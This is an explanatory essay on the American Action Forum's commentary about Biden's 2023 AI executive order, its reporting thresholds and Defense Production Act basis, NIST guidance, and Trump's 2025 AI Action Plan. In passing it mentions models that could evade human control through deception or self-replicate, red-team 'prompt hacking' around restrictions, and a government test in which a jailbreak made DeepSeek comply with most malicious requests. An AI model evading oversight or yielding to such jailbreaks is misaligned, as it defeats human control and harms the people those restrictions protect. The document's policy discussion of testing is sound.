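# The American Action Forum on Biden's AI Executive Order and Trump's AI Action Plan

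## The American Action Forum and what Biden's 2023 order required

The American Action Forum (AAF) is a center-right policy institute in Washington that publishes short analyses of economic and regulatory policy. Its analysts have written about federal AI policy since at least 2016. They have assessed both President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Biden's order imposed reporting requirements on developers of the largest AI models and gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks. Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

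### The institute

The president of the American Action Forum (AAF) is Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist who directed the Congressional Budget Office from 2003 to 2005. According to AAF's *Douglas Holtz-Eakin* page, he founded the institute in 2009. InfluenceWatch, in *American Action Forum*, credits a wider group of Republican strategists and former officeholders, who set up the American Action Network at the same time. The Network runs advertisements for Republican congressional candidates. FactCheck.org, in *American Action Network / American Action Forum* (2011), described AAF as the Network's policy arm and "sister organization". AAF states on its *About* page that no political group controls it or is affiliated with it.

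That is hard to reconcile with AAF's funding. Grantable's *American Action Forum Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $1.25 million in grants from the Network to AAF between 2021 and 2024, more than from any other donor. The compilation is a secondary source, but its figure for another large donor, the drug industry group PhRMA, matches the $275,000 that the political reform group Issue One reported for 2023.

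AAF does not have to name its donors. Its tax filings, reproduced in ProPublica's *American Action Forum Inc*, show revenue of $3.98 million in the year to June 2024, 98.5 percent of it from contributions. The grants in Grantable's list total $4.9 million for 2020 to 2024, roughly a quarter of AAF's revenue over about the same period, so most of the money has no publicly known source. The Hewlett Foundation's *American Action Forum* page records $100,000 for general support in July 2024. Google, an AI developer that had a direct stake in rules for large AI models, includes AAF in *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), its list of groups that receive the largest contributions from its US policy team. But the list gives no amounts and has hundreds of names, including the liberal Center for American Progress, so it is weak evidence about what motivates AAF's analysts.

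Most of AAF's publications on AI are "insights", which are brief signed analyses. Its "comments for the record" are submissions to government agencies. Holtz-Eakin also writes a daily column for AAF's morning newsletter, the Daily Dish, according to Wilkow Majority's *Douglas Holtz Eakin*. AAF states that it takes no policy positions as an organization and that the views in its publications belong to its individual experts, so "AAF's view" is shorthand for the view of the analyst who signed the piece.

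### A first verdict, in 2019

Trump signed his first AI order, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on February 11, 2019. The next day, the American Action Forum published an insight, *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), by Will Rinehart, whom it introduced in a press release as its director of technology and innovation policy.

Rinehart called the order an important first step that left the biggest and toughest questions unsettled, including how much the government should spend on research and education. Trump had told agencies to treat AI as a research priority without raising the total research budget. Rinehart did not see this as clearly a failing, since total spending might already be at the right level but go to the wrong mix of technologies. The order also told the White House budget office to survey agencies' AI rules and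 then issue a memo, which Rinehart thought could open the way to deregulation. But executive orders do not apply to independent agencies, so the survey would miss the Federal Trade Commission, which Rinehart considered the most important regulator of AI. Rinehart expected later memos and directives to matter more than the order itself. If agencies then asked for more money, the White House and Congress would have to make the hard decisions.

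Much of this applies equally well to Biden's order, which was far longer and also left independent regulators outside its commands.

### What a president can order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. A president can use one to set agencies' priorities and deadlines, make rules for the government's own conduct, and exercise powers Congress has already granted by statute. It cannot create new statutory powers or appropriate money, and a successor can cancel it with a signature.

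The text of Biden's order, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), includes these limits. Section 13 required agencies to act within existing law and "subject to the availability of appropriations", and it gave nobody a right to enforce the order against the government in court. Section 3 excluded independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from the definition of "agency". Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the order "specifically instructs" the commission to use its rulemaking authority to keep AI markets competitive, but the order only "encouraged" the commission to consider doing so, as it saw fit.

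Biden therefore needed a statute to impose duties on private companies. For the reporting rules, he chose the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct, support and survey private industry for national defense. The order cites the Act without naming a particular provision. The power to survey industry fits the reporting rules most closely, but people soon disputed whether Biden could properly use the Act this way.

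### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". These companies would then have to report to the federal government "on an ongoing basis".

By the order's definition, such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

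- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

Safeguards made no difference to the classification. A model that refused dangerous requests still met the definition if the underlying ability was there.

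A developer had to report its current and planned training and the physical and cyber protections for it. It also had to disclose who owned and who possessed the model's weights (the parameters, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model) and how the company guarded them. The developer had to include the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what it had done in response.

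The red-team tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes mostly voluntary technical standards. That guidance did not yet exist, so in the meantime companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The interim rule did not require companies to run these tests, and nothing in section 4.2 required them to get permission before training or releasing a model.

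The order also required any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

### The thresholds, worked through

A developer cannot easily know in advance whether a model will turn out to be dangerous. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, these limits applied:

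| What | Report if it exceeds |
|---|---|
| Any AI model | 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data center | network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as one addition or one multiplication. For language models there is a usual approximation:

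training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that the model processes. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter, which gives the 6.

Training a model with one trillion parameters (10^12) on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit of 10^26. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer has to report. A model this size reaches the limit at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The weakness of a compute threshold is that nothing special happens to a model's abilities at that point. Its merit is that the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens, and so knows before training begins whether the model will have to be reported.

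The biological limit is a thousand times lower and covers much smaller models. Training a model with five billion parameters on four trillion tokens of sequence data takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the limit. That model has far fewer than the "tens of billions" of parameters in the order's definition, but the interim rule covered "any model" above the limit, so on a literal reading its developer still had to report.

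The cluster limit is consistent with the general one. At 10^20 operations per second, a cluster running at its full theoretical rate reaches the general limit of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, and the biological limit in under 17 minutes. Real training runs fall short of the theoretical rate. At 40 percent of it, for example, reaching the general limit takes 29 days. The duties to report clusters and models were independent, so a developer who ran a cluster a fifth as fast at its full rate for 58 days would have to report the model but not the cluster.

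### Tasks for the agencies

Most of the order consisted of instructions for government departments. These fall into a few types, and the table gives one or two examples of each.

| Type | Task | Responsible | Deadline after October 30, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Best practices for safe and secure AI, and for red-team tests | Commerce, through NIST | 270 days |
| Reports | Effects of AI on the labor market | Council of Economic Advisers | 180 days |
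| Reports | How financial firms can manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks | Treasury | 150 days |
| Proposed rules | Cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models with potential for cyberattacks | Commerce | 90 days |
| Hiring | Review of the need for faster hiring of AI specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 60 days |
| Government use | Guidance to agencies on their own use of AI | Office of Management and Budget | 150 days |

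The cloud rules were based on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. The guidance on government use had the most immediate force, because a president can bind agencies directly. Each agency had to name a chief AI officer within 60 days of receiving the guidance. Agencies also had to follow minimum practices wherever their AI systems affected people's rights or safety. These included, where appropriate, notifying the people affected and having humans review adverse decisions. But the order discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright.

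On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) that agencies had completed every action due in that year on schedule, "more than one hundred in all". It also reported that AI developers had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters, and that the government had hired over 250 AI specialists. The tally is the administration's own, and many of the actions it counts only called for a plan, a report or a proposal. For instance, a rule requiring companies to report every quarter was still a proposal, which Commerce had put forward the month before. Rinehart's 2019 remark about later memos and directives applies here too, since part of the order's substance was still to come after a year.

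### NIST's assignments

AAF's main comment on the order went to NIST and addressed the agency's work under sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11. NIST could build on the AI Risk Management Framework it had published in January 2023, a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.

Section 4.1 gave NIST the most. Within 270 days, by July 26, 2024, the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through" NIST's director, was to:

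- write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI
- write a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, covering generative AI and dual-use foundation models
- launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity
- establish guidelines that help developers run red-team tests, above all on dual-use foundation models, with an exception for AI inside national security systems
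- help make testing environments available, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation

The order's stated purpose for the first three was "promoting consensus industry standards", NIST's usual voluntary approach. The red-team guidelines had a different effect because section 4.2 made them the basis for what companies had to report.

Other parts of the order moved toward making voluntary guidance mandatory. Section 4.3 required the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It then directed White House officials to coordinate steps to mandate all or suitable parts of those guidelines, by regulation or other means. The minimum practices for agencies' own AI drew partly on the same framework.

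Section 4.5 dealt with synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio and text that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. The Secretary of Commerce had 240 days to report on existing and possible standards and techniques for tracing where content came from, labeling synthetic content (with watermarks, for example) and detecting it. The report also had to cover ways to prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Guidance on the available tools was due 180 days later. The budget office would then consult the Commerce Secretary, "acting through" NIST's director, and others before telling agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. Section 4.5 doesn't mention NIST by name anywhere else.

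Section 11, on work abroad, directed the Commerce Secretary to lead an effort with allies and standards organizations on common AI standards, and to produce a plan within 270 days. The plan could cover terminology, data handling, the trustworthiness of AI systems and risk management, and the Secretary had to follow the principles of the AI Risk Management Framework in carrying it out. A progress report to the president was due 180 days after the plan. The section named NIST's director only in a smaller project, a playbook on AI in global development that the State Department and the US Agency for International Development were to publish within a year.

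## AAF's response to the order and its advice to NIST, 2023 to 2024

AAF's earliest known commentary on Biden's order is a February 2, 2024 comment to NIST, three months after Biden signed it. Two weeks after the signing, AAF published its *Primer* (2023) on training AI models with copyrighted work, which covers Congress, the Copyright Office and the Federal Trade Commission but not the order. AAF assessed the order as a whole only after Trump won the November 2024 election, when repeal was already likely.

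### The order as a whole

Angela Luna, an AAF technology analyst, wrote the fuller of two assessments, a *Primer* on the Biden administration's approach to AI regulation. She reported that the order had "drawn significant scrutiny" because it let agencies write a wide range of regulations that could hamstring AI development. *AI Policy in Transition* also attributes this concern to others, naming Trump and JD Vance, then vice president-elect, who argued that such regulation protects big technology companies from startups. Neither piece identifies a specific rule that would hamstring development, which is a significant omission because only a few of the order's tasks could lead to binding rules for companies.

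Luna's own judgments were milder. Luna wrote that agencies had "laid a foundation" that the next administration could build on, and that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework guided companies without imposing rigid mandates. Luna listed the framework among initiatives that came largely from the order, but NIST had published it nine months before the order, and Congress had called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Luna's main reservation was that the order's policies needed legislation to outlast Biden's presidency. But Congress was divided over how to regulate and what to fund, which Luna thought partly explained why Biden had turned to the agencies. AAF was tracking more than 120 AI bills, and Luna expected most to fail.

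AAF's comment to NIST and its two later assessments do not address the reporting requirements or the Defense Production Act. Its position can't be inferred from the views of other right-of-center groups, because those groups disagreed. R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* accused Biden of stretching the Act. Foundation for American Innovation's *White House Policy on AI* praised much in the order, including parts of its treatment of dual-use foundation models.

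### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the government could secure defense supplies. Twenty state attorneys general objected that a law with this purpose gives a president no power to demand AI test results. The New Atlantis' *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that using the Act to regulate an emerging technology "surely strains the law's intent".

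Defenders relied on the Act's power to survey industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of the reporting rules, presented them as an extension of its "long history conducting defense industrial base surveys". The law firm Skadden accepted in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) that the Act lets the bureau conduct such surveys.

The Act's text favors the defenders on the basic power to require information. Section 705 lets the president obtain information and require reports from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly includes "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support the national defense, which the Act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. None of this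 language limits the government to asking about goods such as steel or ammunition. It is reasonable to count a company that trains models to find and exploit software flaws automatically as part of the industrial base, and to count that ability as one of the base's capabilities.

The critics have a stronger case about how far the power goes. An industrial survey usually measures what an industry can produce at a single point in time. Biden wanted a continuing record of safety tests and of who held model weights, even for models with no military customer. Section 705 also requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand and to make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, judges have had to interpret limits like these themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable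 reading. Section 705 is also only a power to collect information, so it would not have let Commerce block a model because of its test results.

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, which would add AI to its existing regulations on industrial base surveys. Skadden pointed out that this would make the reporting ongoing and periodic. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would report every quarter on their plans for the following six months, so a training run planned well ahead would appear in two reports before it began. The bureau kept the order's general threshold for models but raised the network speed for reportable clusters from 100 to 300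 gigabits per second.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called the proposal an abuse of the Act that would burden developers and threaten proprietary information. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) but urged Congress to authorize it explicitly, which would have settled the legal question. The Institute for Law & AI concluded from the public comments that a court challenge was unlikely and that the requirements would last unless the next administration dropped them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* records that Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Commerce had not yet issued a final rule, and no court ever ruled on the dispute.

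AAF came closest to addressing this dispute when Luna remarked that agencies, with no new mandates from Congress, had to work within their current authority. Everyone in the dispute accepted this but disagreed about whether the reporting rules stayed within that authority. Luna offered no opinion on that question.

### How the AI Risk Management Framework works

Joshua Levine, then another AAF technology analyst, wrote the comment to NIST with Danny Doherty, according to American Action Forum's *Joshua Levine* page. The comment answered a request for information, a public notice in which an agency asks outsiders for evidence and advice before it acts. American Action Forum's *Request for Information (RFI) Related to NIST's Assignments* (2024) called NIST an "ideal candidate" to write AI guidelines because of its experience with two earlier voluntary guides, the AI Risk Management Framework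 and the Cybersecurity Framework.

The AI framework treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It lists qualities of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security, privacy, transparency and fairness, and says these can conflict. It divides a company's work into four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. To govern the risk, the company makes an executive responsible for the product and decides who can stop a release. To map the risk, staff write down what the software is for and whom it affects, and they notice that the employer pays for it while rejected applicants bear most of the harm from its errors. To measure the risk, they test the software and find that it recommends 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, a ratio of 0.7. Under a 1978 rule of thumb,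 US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. To manage the risk, the company retrains the model, restricts its use or withdraws it, and keeps checking the results after release.

The 0.8 in this example comes from employment law, and the framework sets no such number. NIST lets each company decide how much risk to tolerate and does not certify the result, so a competitor could settle for 0.6 and still say it uses the framework. Levine and Doherty valued this flexibility and liked that NIST designed the framework to be revised regularly.

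### AAF's advice on synthetic content and training data

Levine and Doherty wanted NIST to start from tools that companies already used. For synthetic content, they named watermarks and provenance tools. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, alters an image or audio clip in a way that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Provenance tools attach a record of a file's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a standard for these records, which are cryptographically signed so that tampering can be detected.

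Levine and Doherty reasoned that developers would adopt familiar tools faster, and that agreement across borders would be easier because international groups had built some of them. This is sensible, but both tools depend on cooperation. A forger can use a model that adds no watermark, and taking a screenshot is enough to lose a provenance record. Levine and Doherty recognized part of this problem and asked NIST for standards against AI that strips or manipulates provenance information. They did not discuss what viewers should conclude from a missing label, which is the harder question because most honest content has no label either.

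As evidence of the economic benefits, they cited forecasts that generative AI could raise global output by 7 percent over ten years. Those forecasts estimate the possible gains from AI but don't show whether NIST guidance would help. The research they cited linking open technical standards to innovation and trust is better evidence, although it concerns standards in general.

They also asked NIST to avoid guidance that would limit training data or require developers to get permission for it. OpenAI had just agreed to pay the publisher Axel Springer for its journalism. Levine and Doherty argued that if such deals became the norm, rich companies could afford them but new entrants and open-source developers could not. They suggested that public programs such as the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, might help. Later in the comment, however,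 they wrote that "recommending thresholds of copyrighted data in models" could be useful for building trust. Such a threshold would limit training data, and they did not reconcile the two suggestions.

AAF wanted NIST to leave decisions about legal responsibility for synthetic content to courts and Congress and confine itself to transparency and identification. This is probably its soundest recommendation, because NIST has no special expertise in liability law. AAF's prediction that liability for unlawful content would probably fall on the person who prompts the model is less well supported. It cited *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but that case concerned YouTube's recommendations, and the Supreme Court declined to rule on Section 230, the 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. At the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch had even suggested that Section 230 might not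 cover AI-generated text.

### AAF's advice on testing and international standards

Levine and Doherty asked NIST to allow for the different ways AI companies test their models. Much red-teaming of chatbots consists of "prompt hacking", in which testers write prompts to try to get around the developer's restrictions. Which attacks work depends on how the developer built and fine-tuned the model, so a single procedure would suit some models badly. Levine and Doherty pointed NIST to the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had already published.

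They worried that attention to harmful outputs was crowding out ordinary security, such as protecting a system from intruders. Drawing on work by Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they proposed using "AI red-teaming" for work on security, privacy and intellectual property, and "AI testing" for checking safety and whether outputs were as intended. This would make it clearer which specialists a company needs. They did not mention a possible side effect. Biden's order defined red-teaming broadly enough to include harmful outputs and misuse. If NIST's guidance had covered only security, companies might have stopped telling the government about tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

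They next proposed that developers share what they learn about attacks, as banks do through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The analogy is good because an attack that works on one model often works on others. They also suggested that unsupervised AI tools, which find patterns without human labels, had the best potential to resist new attacks. They cited a 2013 paper on how quantum computers might speed up the sorting of data, but that paper is no evidence for the claim.

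They wanted NIST to use the AI Risk Management Framework abroad as a foundation for common definitions and practices. The framework draws on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which had also influenced policy in Britain, Japan and the European Union. They also recommended the US government's 2023 standards strategy, which gives companies and civil society a large role.

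They were wary of the EU, whose AI Act was then close to adoption and could set minimum rules for the rest of the world. As evidence, they pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's 2018 privacy law. One study they cited, by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the rate of new apps fell by half. The study is strong evidence that a broad, binding law can reduce entry into a market, but weaker evidence about technical standards, which were NIST's task. They also warned that China was working to influence international standards bodies, and that other governments could use such bodies against American goals.

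### Whether voluntary guidance stays voluntary

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute saw a danger in the kind of guidance that AAF was recommending. Reason reported that he thought the order was letting agencies "gradually convert voluntary guidelines into a sort of back-door regulatory regime", and he feared this would bypass Congress. Levine and Doherty did not warn NIST of this. One reason they gave for encouraging wide adoption by industry was that it "could help spur congressional approval" for regulatory agencies to put NIST's guidance into effect.

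Thierer's route had a precedent. NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance, and in 2017 Trump ordered every federal agency to use it. Biden's budget office took a similar step with AI in its draft guidance of November 2023. Beeck Center's *Response Letter to OMB's 'Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management'* (2023) notes that the draft built on the AI Risk Management Framework, and World Privacy Forum's *WPF comments to OMB regarding its Draft Memorandum* (2023) says it would make certain risk practices mandatory for agencies. Agencies could meet these requirements only if their suppliers gave them the necessary information. Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government's private sector regulation* says the government buys so much that its technical standards can shape products for everyone.

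States can do the same through legislation. Colorado's AI law, which the governor signed in May 2024, required companies using high-risk systems to run a risk management program and named NIST's framework as a benchmark for judging it. Companies that followed the framework and corrected their own violations would have a legal defense. AAF later listed Colorado's law among those that could raise compliance costs nationwide, without mentioning that the law relied on a framework AAF had praised. Even without a statute, a judge in a negligence case can admit a published standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

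So a company can ignore NIST's guidance without penalty only as long as no customer, state or court relies on it. The guidance can still be useful, since a defense for companies that follow a known standard may cost them less than a new set of state rules. But its flexibility becomes a problem once a legal duty refers to it. The seller of hiring software in the earlier example can choose its own limit under the framework, but it can't be sure that a judge will accept that choice. Levine and Doherty asked for clear standards to encourage investment and flexible ones to encourage innovation, but guidance that becomes law may have to sacrifice some clarity or some flexibility.

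### Flexible guidance and severe risks

Levine and Doherty discussed cyberattacks but not the other two dangers in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model: helping people make weapons of mass destruction and evading human control.

AAF's case for flexible testing still applies to those dangers. If NIST fixed a list of test questions, developers could train their models to pass it, and the list would soon be out of date. But a firm duty to test and report can still allow flexibility in how to test, and Biden's order was an attempt to combine the two. AAF's comment makes a good case for flexible methods but does not discuss the duty.

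The duty matters more as the possible harm grows. If one seller of hiring software is careless, applicants screened by its more careful competitors are still protected. But if a model could help someone start an epidemic, one careless developer can be enough to allow a catastrophe. Suppose ten developers can build such a model, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of testing it properly without being forced to. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a high rate of voluntary compliance can be reassuring about ordinary harms but not about catastrophic ones.

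NIST did include severe risks in its guidance. The companion to the framework, published in July 2024, lists twelve risks of generative AI, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The actions it suggests to developers are voluntary.

More recent evidence on both sides comes from the voluntary federal testing of advanced models under an order Trump signed in June 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* expects the leading American developers to take part, if only to avoid stricter regulation. It also warns that other models may soon match the hacking abilities of those developers' models, and that researchers have already used models anyone can download to find some of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found. A mandatory American rule would cover domestic developers who decline voluntary testing,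 but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer who releases a model openly.

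## The revocation and the AI Action Plan, 2025 to 2026

### What ended and what survived

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. On January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It required White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. It also gave the officials 180 days to write an action plan. People often treat the revocation and the January 23 order as one step. For example, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order Trump signed that December, attributes the revocation to order 14179.

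The revocation ended companies' duty to report large training runs and computing clusters. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI* predicted that completed projects, such as NIST's companion on generative AI, would probably survive, while continuing programs and regulations were more vulnerable. The AI Risk Management Framework did not depend on Biden's order. In April 2025, according to Brookings' *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, the Trump administration replaced Biden's rules for agencies' own use of AI. The new rules kept chief AI officers and required minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

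NIST's AI Safety Institute survived too. The Commerce Department had announced it two days after Biden signed the order. The order never mentioned the institute, though the institute did much of NIST's work under it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its main job became testing models, under voluntary agreements with developers, for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. Lutnick also wanted it to assess foreign models and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American ones.

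*The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, which Luna wrote for AAF in March 2025, summarizes the advice that companies and advocacy groups had sent the White House about the plan. NITRD, the federal computing research program, lists 10,068 responses. The paper mentions no submission from AAF. Although AAF had expected the revocation, the paper does not discuss it or what the government lost when the reporting rules ended.

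Some of the advice Luna summarized would have restored parts of Biden's approach. Anthropic wanted the government to test models for biological and cyber risks, and the Center for AI Policy wanted mandatory outside audits. R Street preferred voluntary standards, led by agencies including NIST. Luna endorsed none of these positions but said that testing systems before and after release, as the Center for Democracy and Technology proposed, would add to the cost of development.

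### The Action Plan

The White House published the Action Plan on July 23, 2025, a day after the deadline. It has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The infrastructure pillar is mostly about faster permits for data centers, a stronger electricity grid and more domestic chip factories. The international pillar combines exports of American AI to allies with tighter enforcement of export controls and resistance to Chinese influence in standards bodies. AAF had urged the last of these in its 2024 comment to NIST.

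The innovation pillar includes a review of federal rules. The White House science office was to ask businesses and the public which regulations held back AI, and the budget office was to work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The Federal Trade Commission was to look again at investigations it had begun under Biden. According to the National Law Review, the plan justified the change by saying that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is a fair word, since most of the binding rules that critics feared did not yet exist.

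The same pillar covers state laws. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls on the budget office to make sure that agencies with discretionary AI funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules may make a grant less effective. It also calls on the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work.

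IAPP's *AI in every home* points out that the plan was not binding, unlike the three executive orders released with it, which covered "woke" AI in government, data center permits and AI exports.

The plan gave NIST and CAISI a good deal to do, including:

- removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework
- evaluating frontier models (the most advanced ones) for national security risks, together with their developers
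- studying Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions
- publishing guidelines to help agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes
- considering a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark for detecting deepfakes

CAISI soon took up the work on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its restrictions, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. Such testing imposes no requirements on companies, and it gives buyers information that developers have little reason to publish.

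The revision of the framework is harder to reconcile with AAF's earlier advice. AAF had praised the framework for being easy to update, but it meant updates that follow changes in technology. AAF had also wanted NIST to use the framework as a basis for international standards, and it is less useful for that purpose if each administration edits it to suit its politics.

### Luna's assessment

The American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan: A Solid First Step, but the Path Remains Long*, published soon after Trump's plan, lists "developing technical standards" among seven areas where the plan takes positive steps. It does not discuss standards further or mention NIST.

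Luna welcomed the review of federal rules as a way to find outdated or inconsistent regulations, but noted that it would leave states free to regulate. Under a "patchwork" of state laws, a developer that sells nationwide has to work out what each state requires. Luna expected the resulting expense and legal uncertainty to slow innovation, especially for small businesses, and argued that a single federal framework would let companies spend more on research.

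Luna also presented arguments against preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law). States can act as "laboratories of democracy", trying out policies that other states or Congress may later copy, and can protect consumers while Congress is slow to act. Some critics object to removing that protection without a federal replacement. Luna took these objections seriously and concluded that the choice belonged to Congress, because only Congress could create a lasting national framework.

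Luna wanted Congress to adopt light-touch regulation, with few rules in advance and targeted safeguards where risks are clear. This was mainly because of the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than law and detailed rules soon go out of date. The pacing problem is a good argument against detailed rules, but it also counts against preemption, because a bad national standard may take years to fix, and in the meantime no state can try anything better. Luna did not say which safeguards Congress should adopt, and mentioned hiring, lending and criminal justice only as examples of what a different, risk-based approach would cover.

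### The evidence on costs

One of the two numbers Luna used to support the point about patchworks was the roughly 700 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. But most bills fail, and companies only have to comply with those that become law. In an earlier American Action Forum primer, Luna reported more than 500 state bills over two years, of which more than 60, or about one in eight, had passed. The two totals are hard to reconcile and presumably come from different trackers. Many of the laws covered elections, education or state governments' own use of AI, and so put little burden on developers.

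The trend supports Luna's view. The American Action Forum's *The Next Phase of AI*, Luna's outlook for 2026, reports that states enacted more than a hundred AI laws in 2025.

The second number is 17 percent, the share of the cost of building an AI system that could go to compliance. Luna attributes it only to "one study", very probably the 2021 study that Andrea Renda and colleagues prepared for the European Commission on the likely costs of the EU's AI Act. They took a system that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated the cost of meeting the proposed requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. The total was €29,277, or 17.2 percent of the development cost.

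That figure applied only to systems the EU would class as high-risk, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of the total. It was also an estimate for a developer not already doing any of the required work. Renda and two co-authors later objected when others quoted 17 percent as the general cost of the law. The Commission's estimate for a high-risk system of the same size was €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent, excluding the cost of verifying compliance.

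A bigger problem for Luna's argument is that the AI Act is a single law for the whole EU. The study measured the cost of complying with one set of rules, which is what supporters of a federal framework want. The cost of a patchwork is the additional cost of complying with several sets. If complying with one law added 4 percent to a developer's costs and complying with five different state laws added 7 percent, replacing the five with a similar federal law would save 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but Luna would need real ones of this kind, and they can't be derived from the 17 percent figure.

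Luna's claim that "almost every small business uses AI" has a similar weakness. It is plausible if it counts any software that includes some AI, but when the Census Bureau asked American firms in mid-2025 whether they used AI to produce goods or services, only about 9 percent said yes. Most small businesses buy AI instead of building it, so developers' compliance costs would affect them mainly through higher prices or fewer products.

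### Can Washington use money to influence state laws?

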